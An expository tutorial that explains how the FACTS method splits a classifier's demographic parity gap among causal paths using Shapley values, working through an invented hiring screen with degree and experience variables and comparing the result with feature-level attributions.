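# Splitting a demographic parity gap among causal paths with Shapley values: what efficiency, linearity and nullity guarantee

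## The gap to be explained, causal graphs and Shapley values

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as invite or reject, lend or refuse, and high risk or low risk. Employers, banks, courts and hospitals use classifiers, which often give the favourable answer to one group at a higher rate than to another. The difference between the two rates is the demographic parity gap. The gap is easy to measure but harder to explain, because group membership can affect a decision by several routes at once, such as schooling and past jobs. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, divide the gap among such routes. Their method, FACTS, combines a diagram of causes with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out a team's earnings.

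### The demographic parity gap

Write $A$ for the protected attribute, which is the group membership under study, with $A = 1$ for the favoured group and $A = 0$ for the other. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value. The gap is

$$\Delta = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0).$$

A gap of zero is demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence. The sign of the gap shows which group has the advantage.

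We will use one invented example throughout. An employer's automatic screen invites applicants to interview only if they have both a degree and work experience. Degrees are twice as common in group 1, and experience is also more common there, among both graduates and non-graduates.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Share with experience, among those without a degree | 0.1 | 0.2 |
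| Share with experience, among those with a degree | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Invitation rate | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |

The gap is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40, which is very large by the usual standards. Under the "four-fifths rule" of US employment regulators, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign, and here group 0's rate is one sixth of group 1's.

Whether such a gap is unjust is a separate question. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, point out that equal selection rates can mean equal outcomes for groups with different qualifications, which some people would find unfair. Rival criteria are based on errors instead. Equalised odds requires the same true positive and false positive rates in both groups, while sufficiency requires a given prediction to be equally reliable in both. When the groups differ in how often the true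 outcome is favourable, no classifier can meet both criteria except in special cases, so someone has to make an ethical choice between them.

An auditor who has settled on demographic parity still learns little from a gap of 0.40. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a single figure like this cannot separate unjustifiable bias from a difference due to legitimate, task-relevant features. An employer who wants to act on the gap needs to know what produces it.

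### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Analysts draw the graph from what they know of the subject or estimate it from data. In the simplest case, every arrow has a definite direction and no chain of arrows leads back to its start.

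The hiring example has five arrows. Group membership influences who gets a degree. It also influences experience directly, as it would if past employers preferred members of group 1 for first jobs. A degree helps people to find work, so an arrow runs from degree to experience. The remaining two arrows run from degree and from experience to the prediction, because the screen reads both. It does not read group membership, and there is no arrow from group straight to prediction. Three routes are left:

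- group → degree → prediction
- group → experience → prediction
- group → degree → experience → prediction

Arrows alone carry no numbers. For those the analyst needs a structural equation for each variable, a function that gives the variable's value from its parents and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything else that influences the variable. Let $U_D$ and $U_E$ be two independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then one set of equations that reproduces the table is this:

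- degree: $D = 1$ if $U_D < 0.4 + 0.4A$, otherwise 0
- experience: $E = 1$ if $U_E < r(A, D)$, otherwise 0, where $r$ is the matching experience rate from the table, such as $r(1,1) = 0.6$
- prediction: $\hat{Y} = D \times E$, with no noise, since the screen follows a fixed rule

With these equations, unlike the table of rates, we can work out what would happen to an individual applicant if only their group changed. An applicant with $U_D = 0.5$ has a degree in group 1, because 0.5 is below 0.8, but would not have one if only the group changed, because 0.5 is above 0.4. Everything that follows relies on holding a person's noise fixed while changing the group value.

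This step assumes that the noise is independent of the protected attribute. Pan and colleagues make this assumption, and also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. In practice, the noise can easily depend on the protected attribute. For example, if family wealth differs between the groups and helps people complete university, the noise term for degrees cannot include wealth. Wealth must either be a separate variable in the graph or be part of the effect represented by the arrow from group to degree.

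### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Suppose two musicians, Ada and Ben, would earn 10 and 20 playing alone at a festival, and 50 playing as a duo. A value function $v$ gives the amount each group would earn, with $v = 0$ when nobody plays. How should Ada and Ben divide the 50?

If they arrive one at a time, each can be paid the amount by which the total rises. If Ada comes first, she gets 10 and Ben gets the remaining 40. If Ben comes first, he gets 20 and Ada gets 30. We have no reason to prefer either order, so we average the two. Ada receives (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and Ben receives (40 + 20)/2 = 30. The total of 50 includes an interaction of 20, money that exists only when both play, and averaging over the orders splits it equally between them.

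With $n$ players the rule is the same, except that there are $n!$ orderings to average over:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orderings}} \big[\, v(B_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i) \,\big],$$

where $B_i$ is the set of players who come before player $i$ in the ordering. Many orderings put the same players before $i$, and collecting these gives the form found in most textbooks, in which the increase that $i$ brings to a team $S$ has weight $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$.

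The rule could look arbitrary. The reason for its popularity is that it is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full team minus the value of the empty team.
- Symmetry: two players who would add equal amounts to every team containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Linearity: the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each.
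- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any team gets nothing.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list the conditions in this form and call the null player condition "nullity". Shapley himself needed only three axioms, according to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*. Shapley's version of efficiency requires the shares within a set $T$ to add up to $v(T)$ whenever the value of any team depends only on which members of $T$ it contains. If we add an outsider to $T$, the enlarged set has the same property and the same value, so the outsider's share must be zero. This version of efficiency therefore implies the null player condition. FACTS extends efficiency, linearity and nullity to causal paths but does not list symmetry.

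### Dividing the gap among features

Researchers applied the rule to a classifier's input features before anyone applied it to paths. The features are the players, and the "earnings" are the prediction $f(x)$ for one person $x$. To value a set of features, we keep this person's values for the features in the set, draw the others at random from the population, and average the resulting predictions. This gives the population's average prediction when the set is empty and $f(x)$ when it contains every feature. Efficiency therefore guarantees that the features' Shapley values add up to $f(x)$ minus that average.

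Lundberg, in *Explaining Quantitative Measures of Fairness*, a workshop paper of 2020, and Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, went from single persons to groups. Average each feature's Shapley value within group 1, and subtract its average within group 0:

$$\Phi(i) = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(x) \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(x) \mid A = 0].$$

The population average is the same for everybody, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the figures $\Phi(i)$ add up to the gap. Begley and colleagues compute the same gap with the opposite sign. They multiply each prediction by $1/p(0)$ for members of group 0 and by $-1/p(1)$ for members of group 1, where $p$ is the group's share of the population, and then average over everyone.

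If the groups in the hiring example are of equal size, 60% of all applicants have a degree, 33% have experience and 28% have both. Consider an applicant who has both. With no features in the set, the average prediction is 0.28. With the degree alone it is 0.33, the chance that a randomly drawn experience value is favourable. With experience alone it is 0.60, and with both it is 1. The degree adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.225. The same calculation for experience gives 0.495. Repeating this for every kind of applicant fills the table.

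| Degree | Experience | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Value for degree | Value for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.225 | 0.495 |
| yes | no | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.025 | −0.305 |
| no | yes | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.440 | 0.160 |
| no | no | 0.54 | 0.16 | −0.140 | −0.140 |

The average value for degree is 0.076 in group 1 and −0.076 in group 0, a difference of 0.152. For experience, the averages are 0.124 and −0.124, a difference of 0.248. The two differences add up to the full gap of 0.40, as they must. This method attributes 38% of the gap to degrees and 62% to experience.

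Such a division can reveal effects that cancel out in the total. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software library, contains a simulation of credit scoring in which two reporting errors push women's scores in opposite directions. The overall gap is indistinguishable from zero, but both errors are clearly visible in the figures for individual features. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues apply a related two-stage method to US census data. Most variants of the method indicate that age and weekly hours count against women and that marital status counts against men.

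The total is also hard to manipulate. Begley and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex. The Shapley value for sex fell to zero. But the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, because marital status and relationship had taken over as proxies and their Shapley values rose to match. The sum still reflected the gap, but the individual values are less reassuring because they changed a lot while the decisions barely changed.

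### Two routes into one feature

A feature's Shapley value does not separate the different ways group membership affects that feature. An employer cannot tell, for example, how much of the 0.248 attributed to experience arises through degrees and how much arises directly from group membership. In group 0, 14% of applicants have experience, compared with 52% in group 1. If group 0 had group 1's degree rate and nothing else changed, its share with experience would rise to 18%, since graduates find work more easily. If group 0 instead kept its own degree rate but had group 1's chances of experience at each level of education, the share would rise to 36%. Wider access to university would address the effect through degrees, while the direct effect would require a change in how employers treat people with the same education.

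Reinterpreting the figure would not help either, because the calculation used only the screen's rule and the frequencies of group, degree and experience, not the causal graph. In a different labour market, people might work first and some employers might later pay for a degree, so that the arrow runs from experience to degree. With suitable rates, this market has exactly the same frequencies as the original one.[^1] The table of Shapley values is then identical, and so are the figures 0.152 and 0.248. But two routes now end in degree and only one ends in experience, so 0.248 reflects a single route here, whereas it combined two in the original market.

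The SHAP article has a similar example. In its simulated credit data, women's income is under-reported, and the method correctly attributes the resulting gap to the feature "reported income". The article acknowledges that this feature would be responsible in the same way if women really earned less, so the explanation could not distinguish the two cases. The lender needs better measurement in the first case, but faces a real difference in risk and a much harder decision in the second.

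Frye and colleagues object that ordinary Shapley values "ignore all causal structure in the data", and they offer two repairs. The first draws the missing features conditionally on the known ones, which avoids absurd combinations such as a husband who has never married. This changes the figures but still uses only frequencies, so it cannot distinguish the two labour markets. The second uses causal knowledge to admit only orderings in which known causes come before their effects, which would distinguish the markets. But the players are still features, so experience still gets one figure for all the effects that pass through it.

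Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with COVID-19, which hit racial and ethnic minorities in the United States harder. They argue that unequal access to care was a main factor, and that both economic status and food insecurity affect access. These are separate causal paths that call for separate public health policies, but a single value for "access to care" would merge them. Pan and colleagues therefore treat the paths, rather than the features, as the players. *On Explaining Unfairness*, a survey by Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), presents FACTS as a response to this neglect of causal relations between features. An analyst can still add up the values of the paths that end in a given feature to get a value for that feature, although it need not equal the ordinary Shapley value. The analyst cannot recover path values from feature values without the graph.

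[^1]: The experience rate is 0.14 in group 0 and 0.52 in group 1. In group 0, the degree rate is about 0.57 among those with experience and about 0.37 among those without. In group 1, the corresponding degree rates are about 0.92 and about 0.67.

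## Which paths count, and what it means to switch one on

A method that treats paths as players needs a full list of the paths and a rule that gives the prediction when only some of them are switched on. FACTS takes the list from the causal graph and builds the rule, its value function, from equations for the variables on the paths. Both steps involve choices that affect what the final figures mean.

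### Active paths and colliders

A path is a chain of linked variables, whichever way the arrows between them point. Some paths cannot make the variables at their two ends dependent. Suppose the employer also records whether each applicant left school during an economic boom, and the screen reads this too. A boom makes it easier to find a first job, but the two groups are equally likely to have left school in one. The graph now contains this path:

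group → experience ← boom → prediction

The arrows from group and boom both point into experience, which makes it a collider on this path. We learn nothing about the boom from an applicant's group, so the path adds nothing to the gap. A path without colliders is active. The path group → experience → prediction also passes through experience, but it is active because one arrow enters experience and the other leaves it.

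A collider stops blocking a path once we select cases by it. Members of group 0 find work less easily, so a larger share of those with experience will usually have had a boom to help them. Group and boom are then dependent among experienced applicants. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, give the general rule that selecting on a collider, or on anything it influences, opens the path, while selecting on any other variable along a path closes it.

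Demographic parity compares whole groups, so the simple definition of an active path is enough. Equal opportunity compares the groups only among people whose true outcome is favourable. Conditioning on that outcome adds paths on which it is a collider, such as group → degree → job success ← experience → prediction. Pan and colleagues include these extra paths and fit separate equations for each value of the true outcome.

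If no active path joins group and prediction, the two are independent and the gap is zero. The gap can also be zero when active paths cancel each other. In an example from Baer and colleagues, a one-unit change in the first variable lowers the last by 6 along one path and raises it by 6 along another. They consider exact cancellation unusual unless someone constructs it, and Pan and colleagues assume it does not occur.

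### Paths with an arrow into the group

An active path can begin with an arrow into the protected attribute. For example, the path group ← X → prediction is active because X influences both ends and is not a collider. It is not a causal path, because the arrows on a causal path all point from the group towards the prediction. Changing a person's group would not change X, so it would not change the prediction through this path.

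Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe a company that hires only highly educated people in an invented society where education reduces religious participation. The company ignores religion, so the whole gap arises along the path religion ← education → decision. In a simulation with 5,000 cases, the gap is as large as possible because the company hires every non-believer and no believer. Yet the estimated total effect of religion on hiring is −0.014, with a direct effect of 0.015 and an indirect effect of 0.02. An auditor who considered only causal paths would leave almost all of the gap unexplained.

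A short identity shows what is missing. Write $\hat{Y}_a$ for the prediction that a person would receive if we set their group to $a$ and let every consequence follow. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, divide the gap like this:

$$\Delta = \big[P(\hat{Y}_1 = 1) - P(\hat{Y}_0 = 1)\big] + \big[P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(\hat{Y}_1 = 1)\big] - \big[P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) - P(\hat{Y}_0 = 1)\big].$$

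The first bracket is the total causal effect of the group. Each of the other two compares a group's actual members with the whole population as it would be if everyone belonged to that group. These two are zero when no variable influences both group and prediction. Otherwise they usually leave a remainder that causal paths cannot explain, which is the reason Pan and colleagues give for including all active paths.

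Zhang and Bareinboim note that their analysis works equally well if the group and X are merely correlated through something unobserved. This matters for race and sex, where an arrow into the group may seem odd because little in a person's life could cause either. Redlining, where a lender rejects people from certain districts, is a common example. Applicants' districts correlate with their race for historical reasons, even though moving house doesn't change anyone's race.

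Zhang and Bareinboim handle these routes by reporting them separately. Write $W_1$ for the values that the mediators, the variables between group and prediction, would take in group 1. Their formula then moves from group 0's rate to group 1's rate in three steps:

- Spurious effect: $P(\hat{Y}_0 = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0)$. This is the difference that would remain between the two sets of people if all of them belonged to group 0.
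- Indirect effect: $P(\hat{Y}_{0,W_1} = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(\hat{Y}_0 = 1 \mid A = 1)$. The mediators now take their group 1 values, while any direct influence on the prediction stays at group 0.
- Direct effect: $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(\hat{Y}_{0,W_1} = 1 \mid A = 1)$. The direct influence changes last.

Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the three contributions always add up to the gap.[^2] In one simulation with a gap of 0.352, the spurious (non-causal) part is 0.231, the direct part 0.075 and the indirect part 0.046. Closing the spurious path would reduce the gap to 0.121, and closing either of the others would reduce it much less.

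In the original hiring example, nothing influences group membership and no arrow runs directly from group to the prediction, so the spurious and direct effects are zero and the indirect effect is the entire 0.40. This is correct, but it does not separate the effect of university access from the effect of biased past employers. FACTS separates them, but it puts causal and non-causal paths in one list and calls both "contributions". A reader who knows the arrows can and should use them to tell the two kinds of path apart. In the religion example, the employer could not reduce the gap without either favouring believers or changing how it uses education.

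Plecko and Bareinboim also divide the spurious part among the common causes by neutralising them one at a time, earlier causes before later ones.

### Edges without a known direction

So far every link, or edge, in the graph has had a direction, but an analyst who learns the graph from data will often not know some of the directions. Suppose X and Z are linked only through Y. In the chain X → Y → Z, X and Z are dependent overall but independent among cases with the same value of Y. The same is true of X ← Y → Z, so the two graphs imply the same independences. Only the collider X → Y ← Z differs, because X and Z are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same value of Y. Data can therefore reveal colliders but leave many other arrows undecided.

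Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) describes how one partially directed graph can represent a class of such graphs. It keeps the arrows that all members of the class share and draws the remaining edges without arrowheads. In an example about physically demanding jobs from Chikahara's *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026), gender and education both influence a physical test score and have no edge between them, so the test score is a collider and both edges keep their arrowheads. Several other edges in the example are drawn without arrowheads.

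In the hiring example, group, degree and experience are all linked to one another, so no independences help us direct the arrows, and the data fit any arrangement of the three arrows that avoids a cycle. This is why the two labour markets of the previous section could have the same frequencies. We know that group membership comes first, so we can direct its edges to degree and experience, but we can't direct the edge between those two unless we know something about how people in this labour market build careers.

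For such graphs, Pan and colleagues call a path potentially active if it is active under at least one way of directing the undirected edges that is consistent with the independences in the data. Some paths are active whichever way the undirected edges point. For example, their graph for COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants and reoffending, has an undirected edge between race and age. Neither can cause the other in an individual, so the edge presumably reflects who enters the data. The path race − age → prediction is active whichever direction that edge takes, because the other edge points from age to the prediction.

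FACTS finds the potential active paths by growing them outwards from the group:

1. Start with every one-step path from the group to a neighbouring variable.
2. Take one of these paths and extend it by each neighbour of its last variable in turn.
3. Discard an extension that could not be active under any permitted direction of the edges.
4. If an extension has reached the prediction, add it to the final list. Otherwise return it to the pile, and repeat until the pile is empty.

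The search can safely discard a path as soon as it has an unavoidable collider, because every part of a potential active path must itself be potentially active. In the hiring example, with all five arrows known, the search starts with group → degree and group → experience. Extending the first gives two complete paths, group → degree → prediction and group → degree → experience → prediction. Extending the second gives the third, group → experience → prediction. The second also extends to group → experience ← degree, which the search drops because experience is a collider.

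If the edge between degree and experience has no direction, the search returns four paths. Two of them, group → degree − experience → prediction and group → experience − degree → prediction, cannot both be active because they need the edge to point in opposite directions. Analysing every possible set of directions would resolve this, but ten undirected edges could require 1,024 separate analyses. Pan and colleagues merge variables instead. Their algorithm finds linked variables where neither consistently comes before the other on the paths from the group, treats them as one variable, deletes any duplicate paths, and repeats until no conflict remains.

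In the hiring example, merging leaves a single path, group → {degree, experience} → prediction, so there is nothing left to divide. Real graphs usually lose less detail. In a US health survey, the poverty index and eligibility for food programmes become one variable, while most of the laboratory measurements stay separate. Merging can be necessary even when every arrow has a direction. If two linked variables both have arrows into the group, active paths from the group can pass through them in either order. Merging makes the path contributions coarser and also affects them in other ways.

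Chikahara groups variables for a different reason. The analyst chooses the clusters before learning the graph, because a small graph of clusters requires far fewer statistical tests than a large graph of single variables, and errors in those tests accumulate. But the arrows between clusters may not determine which clusters are independent, because an arrow may enter a cluster at one variable while another leaves from a second variable that has no connection to the first. FACTS avoids this problem because it merges only linked variables, on paths it has already found.

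### What a switched-on path carries

With the list complete, FACTS needs a value for every set of switched-on paths. Take a person with features $x$ and actual group $a$, and let $T$ be the set of paths that are on. The calculation has five steps:

1. Fit an equation for each variable on the paths. The inputs are its direct predecessors, meaning the linked variables that come before it on the way from the group, together with any features unrelated to the group and a noise term.
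2. Work out this person's noise terms from their record, and keep them fixed from now on.
3. Draw a substitute group value $a'$ at random from the population.
4. Recompute the variables, letting the real value $a$ travel along the paths in $T$ and the substitute $a'$ along all the others.
5. Give the resulting features to the classifier, and average its predictions over the possible draws of $a'$.

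In symbols,

$$v_x(T) = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P(A)}\big[\, f(\text{features with } a \text{ along } T \text{ and } a' \text{ along the other paths}) \,\big].$$

When every path is on, the person keeps their actual features and the value is $f(x)$. When every path is off, their actual group does not affect the value, and they differ from other people only in their noise and the features unrelated to group.

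In the fourth step, a variable may have to send different values to different successors, which does not happen with features. Call the three hiring paths α (group → degree → prediction), β (group → experience → prediction) and γ (group → degree → experience → prediction). Degree lies on both α and γ. If α is on and γ is off, the prediction must use the degree this person has in their real group, while the equation for experience must use the degree they would have if group were set to the substitute value.

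Write $D(z)$ for the degree a person would have with group value $z$, and $E(z, d)$ for the experience they would have with group value $z$ and degree $d$. If the three paths carry the values $z_\alpha$, $z_\beta$ and $z_\gamma$, the prediction is

$$D(z_\alpha) \times E\big(z_\beta,\, D(z_\gamma)\big).$$

The earlier applicant with $U_D = 0.5$ has a degree in group 1 but would not have one in group 0. Suppose she belongs to group 1 and has $U_E = 0.15$. Because 0.15 is below 0.6, she also has experience, and the screen invites her. Now suppose α and β are on, γ is off, and the substitute value is 0. Path α carries her real group value, so the screen reads a degree. Path γ carries the substitute, with which she would have no degree, so her chance of experience is 0.2, the chance for a member of group 1 without a degree. Since 0.15 is below 0.2, she still has experience and the screen invites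 her. If we switch β off as well, her chance of experience falls to 0.1, so she loses the experience and the screen rejects her.

This way of calculating treats an applicant as both having and lacking a degree, which is impossible for a real applicant, but it is older than FACTS. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) gives a general definition that works backwards from the outcome. Each variable takes one version of a parent if the arrow between them lies on a chosen path, and the other version if it does not. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) describes the same structure in a medical example. Alcohol affects body mass index, body mass index affects a liver enzyme, and all three may affect blood pressure. Separating the routes completely would require two values of body mass index at once. The paper's decomposition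 leaves out such combinations because data cannot determine them.

FACTS draws the substitute from the population, whereas the earlier work fixes it at a reference group. It also applies the procedure to non-causal paths, where "switching on" means something weaker. On the path religion ← education → decision, FACTS treats religion as the direct predecessor of education, because it orders the variables starting from the protected attribute, regardless of which way the arrows point. It therefore fits an equation that predicts education from religion, even though education is the cause. A believer's substitute education is the level this equation gives for a non-believer with the same noise term. This comparison describes how the two groups differ, but not what would happen to someone whose religion changed.

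### The eight values in the hiring example

We can now calculate the invitation rate for every combination of the three switches. Write α = 1 when path α carries the value for group 1 and α = 0 when it carries the value for group 0, and likewise for β and γ. Each applicant has one noise draw for degree, which applies to both versions of that variable. Anyone who would have a degree in group 0 would therefore also have one in group 1, an assumption that the recorded data cannot confirm. It divides the applicants into three types:

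- 40% would have a degree in either group. The screen invites those with experience, and their chance of experience is 0.2 with β off and 0.6 with β on. Neither α nor γ makes any difference to them.
- 40% would have a degree only in group 1. The screen invites none of them unless α is on. Their chance of experience is then 0.1 with β and γ both off, 0.2 with just one of them on, and 0.6 with both on.
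- 20% would have no degree in either group, and the screen always rejects them.

Adding the first two types gives the invitation rate $h$ for each combination.

| α | β | γ | Calculation | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.32 |
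| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.48 |

The first and last rows are the actual rates for groups 0 and 1. One formula covers the whole table:

$$h = 0.08 + 0.04\alpha + 0.16\beta + 0.04\alpha\beta + 0.04\alpha\gamma + 0.12\alpha\beta\gamma.$$

The terms with more than one switch are interactions. Path γ appears only in such terms, always with α. It gives experience to people who would have a degree only if they were in group 1. When α is off, the screen rejects all of them for lacking a degree.

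We can also use the table to compute the FACTS value function averaged over a group. Suppose the two groups are equally large and α and β are on. For members of group 1, half of the substitute draws are 1, which changes nothing and gives a rate of 0.48. The other half are 0, which gives the row 110 and a rate of 0.32, so the average value is 0.40. For members of group 0, α and β carry 0 and only γ carries the draw. The rate is 0.08 whether the draw is 0 or 1, so the average value is 0.08. The two averages differ by 0.32.

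The effect of a single path depends on which other paths are on. Switching on β raises the invitation rate by 0.16 if α is off, whether or not γ is on. The increase is 0.20 if α is on and γ is off, and 0.32 if both are on. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, study a graph that also has a direct arrow from cause to outcome. That graph has four paths, and the effect of each can be defined in eight ways. Even with a single mediator, they write, the choice between versions is in many contexts "somewhat arbitrary", because it only decides which path receives the interaction.

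[^2]: Zhang and Bareinboim define the direct effect with the opposite sign and subtract it, which gives the same result. They also derive a second version of the formula with the steps in a different order.

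## Averaging over the orders in which paths are switched on

Switching on a path changes the invitation rate by an amount that depends on which other paths are already on, so we have to decide which amount to count. If we measured each path in the hiring example with the other two off, α (group → degree → prediction) would contribute 0.04, β (group → experience → prediction) 0.16, and γ (group → degree → experience → prediction) nothing. The total would be 0.20, half of the gap. If we measured each path with the other two already on, the contributions would be 0.24, 0.32 and 0.16, and the total would be 0.72, almost twice the gap.

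Medical statisticians have the same problem when a treatment works through a series of events. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) notes that the effects do not add up to the total from either starting point. It solves this with Shapley's rule, averaging over all orders in which the parts of the process can change, as FACTS does with the orders in which paths are switched on.

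### From one person to the gap

Let $B_\pi(p)$ be the set of paths that come before path $p$ in an ordering $\pi$. With $n$ paths there are $n!$ orderings, and FACTS weights them equally. The contribution of path $p$ to the prediction for a person $x$ is the average change when $p$ comes on:

$$\phi_x(p) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[\, v_x(B_\pi(p) \cup \{p\}) - v_x(B_\pi(p)) \,\big].$$

To get from persons to groups, Pan and colleagues take the same step as the feature-based methods. The path contribution to the gap is the average within group 1 minus the average within group 0:

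$$\Phi(p) = \mathbb{E}[\phi_x(p) \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_x(p) \mid A = 0].$$

The screen invites the applicant from the previous section who belongs to group 1 and has $U_D = 0.5$ and $U_E = 0.15$. She has a degree but would not have one in group 0. If the groups are of equal size, half of the substitute draws are 1, and with those she is invited whichever switches are on. When the draw is 0, she needs α on to have a degree and β or γ on to have experience. Her value is therefore 1 if α and at least one of β and γ are on, and 0.5 otherwise.

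Path α adds nothing when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orderings, and adds 0.5 in the other four. Its contribution is 4/6 × 0.5 = 1/3. Path β adds 0.5 only in the ordering αβγ, because in every other ordering either α is still off or γ has already given her the experience. Its contribution is 1/12, and the same reasoning gives 1/12 for γ. The three contributions add up to 0.5, the difference between her actual prediction of 1 and the 0.5 she would get on average if her group were drawn at random.

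### The six orderings in the hiring example

We could repeat this for every applicant and average, but it is quicker to use the invitation rates $h$ from the previous section. In those rates, a path that is off always carries the value for group 0, whereas FACTS draws the substitute at random. The next subsection shows that this difference does not affect $\Phi$. Each row below starts at group 0's rate of 0.08 and ends at group 1's rate of 0.48.

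| Ordering | Invitation rate after each step | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβγ | 0.08, 0.12, 0.32, 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| αγβ | 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| βαγ | 0.08, 0.24, 0.32, 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| βγα | 0.08, 0.24, 0.24, 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |
| γαβ | 0.08, 0.08, 0.16, 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0 |
| γβα | 0.08, 0.08, 0.24, 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

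The path through experience alone accounts for 55% of the gap, the path through the degree alone for 30%, and the path through both for 15%. Feature values could not show the employer that, of the 0.28 that reaches the screen through experience, 0.22 comes directly from group membership and 0.06 comes through degrees.

The ordinary Shapley values were 0.248 for experience and 0.152 for degree, compared with 0.28 and 0.12 under FACTS. The values differ because the ordinary method replaces an applicant's experience with that of a random applicant, while FACTS recomputes the same applicant's experience for another group value.

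The averages do not predict how much a reform would shrink the gap. If group 0 had group 1's chances of experience at each level of education, its invitation rate would rise from 0.08 to 0.24, and the gap would shrink by 0.16. If group 1 had group 0's chances, its rate would fall from 0.48 to 0.16, and the gap would shrink by 0.32. The average contribution of 0.22 lies between these two reductions.

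There is a shortcut that avoids listing the orderings. Recall the formula for the invitation rates:

$$h = 0.08 + 0.04\alpha + 0.16\beta + 0.04\alpha\beta + 0.04\alpha\gamma + 0.12\alpha\beta\gamma.$$

The last term adds 0.12 only when all three paths are on, so in any ordering the whole 0.12 goes to the path that comes last. Each path comes last in a third of the orderings, so each receives 0.04 on average. In the same way, the two paths in a pairwise term receive half each. This gives:

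- α: 0.04 + 0.04/2 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/3 = 0.12
- β: 0.16 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/3 = 0.22
- γ: 0.04/2 + 0.12/3 = 0.06

The shortcut works for any game. In game theory, a team's dividend, an idea from the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of the team's value that none of its smaller teams can account for. As *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the team's members. The coefficients in $h$ are the dividends of the corresponding sets of paths.

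The shortcut also makes it easy to see that interaction accounts for all of γ's 0.06, two thirds of α's 0.12 and about a quarter of β's 0.22. The three averages alone don't show this, so someone who saw only them might wrongly expect γ to raise the invitation rate even while α is off.

### Why the sizes of the groups drop out

The contributions that FACTS assigns to paths do not depend on the relative sizes of the groups, provided that nothing in the graph influences group membership and the noise is independent of it. Although FACTS draws the substitute group value from the population, the contributions would be the same if group 1 made up 90% of applicants instead of half. Pan and colleagues do not list this property, but we can derive it from their formulas.

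Let $q$ be group 1's share of the population, $P$ the set of all paths, and $h(T)$ the invitation rate when the paths in $T$ are switched on (carry 1) and all others carry 0.

1. For members of group 1, the paths in $T$ carry 1. The others carry the substitute, which is 1 with probability $q$. The average value is $q\,h(P) + (1-q)\,h(T)$.
2. For members of group 0, the paths in $T$ carry 0 and the others again carry the substitute. The average value is $q\,h(P \setminus T) + (1-q)\,h(\emptyset)$, where $P \setminus T$ means the paths outside $T$.
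3. Subtract the second average from the first, and look at how the difference changes when path $p$ joins $T$. The terms $h(P)$ and $h(\emptyset)$ cancel, and the change is

$$(1-q)\,\big[h(T \cup p) - h(T)\big] + q\,\big[h(P \setminus T) - h(P \setminus (T \cup p))\big].$$

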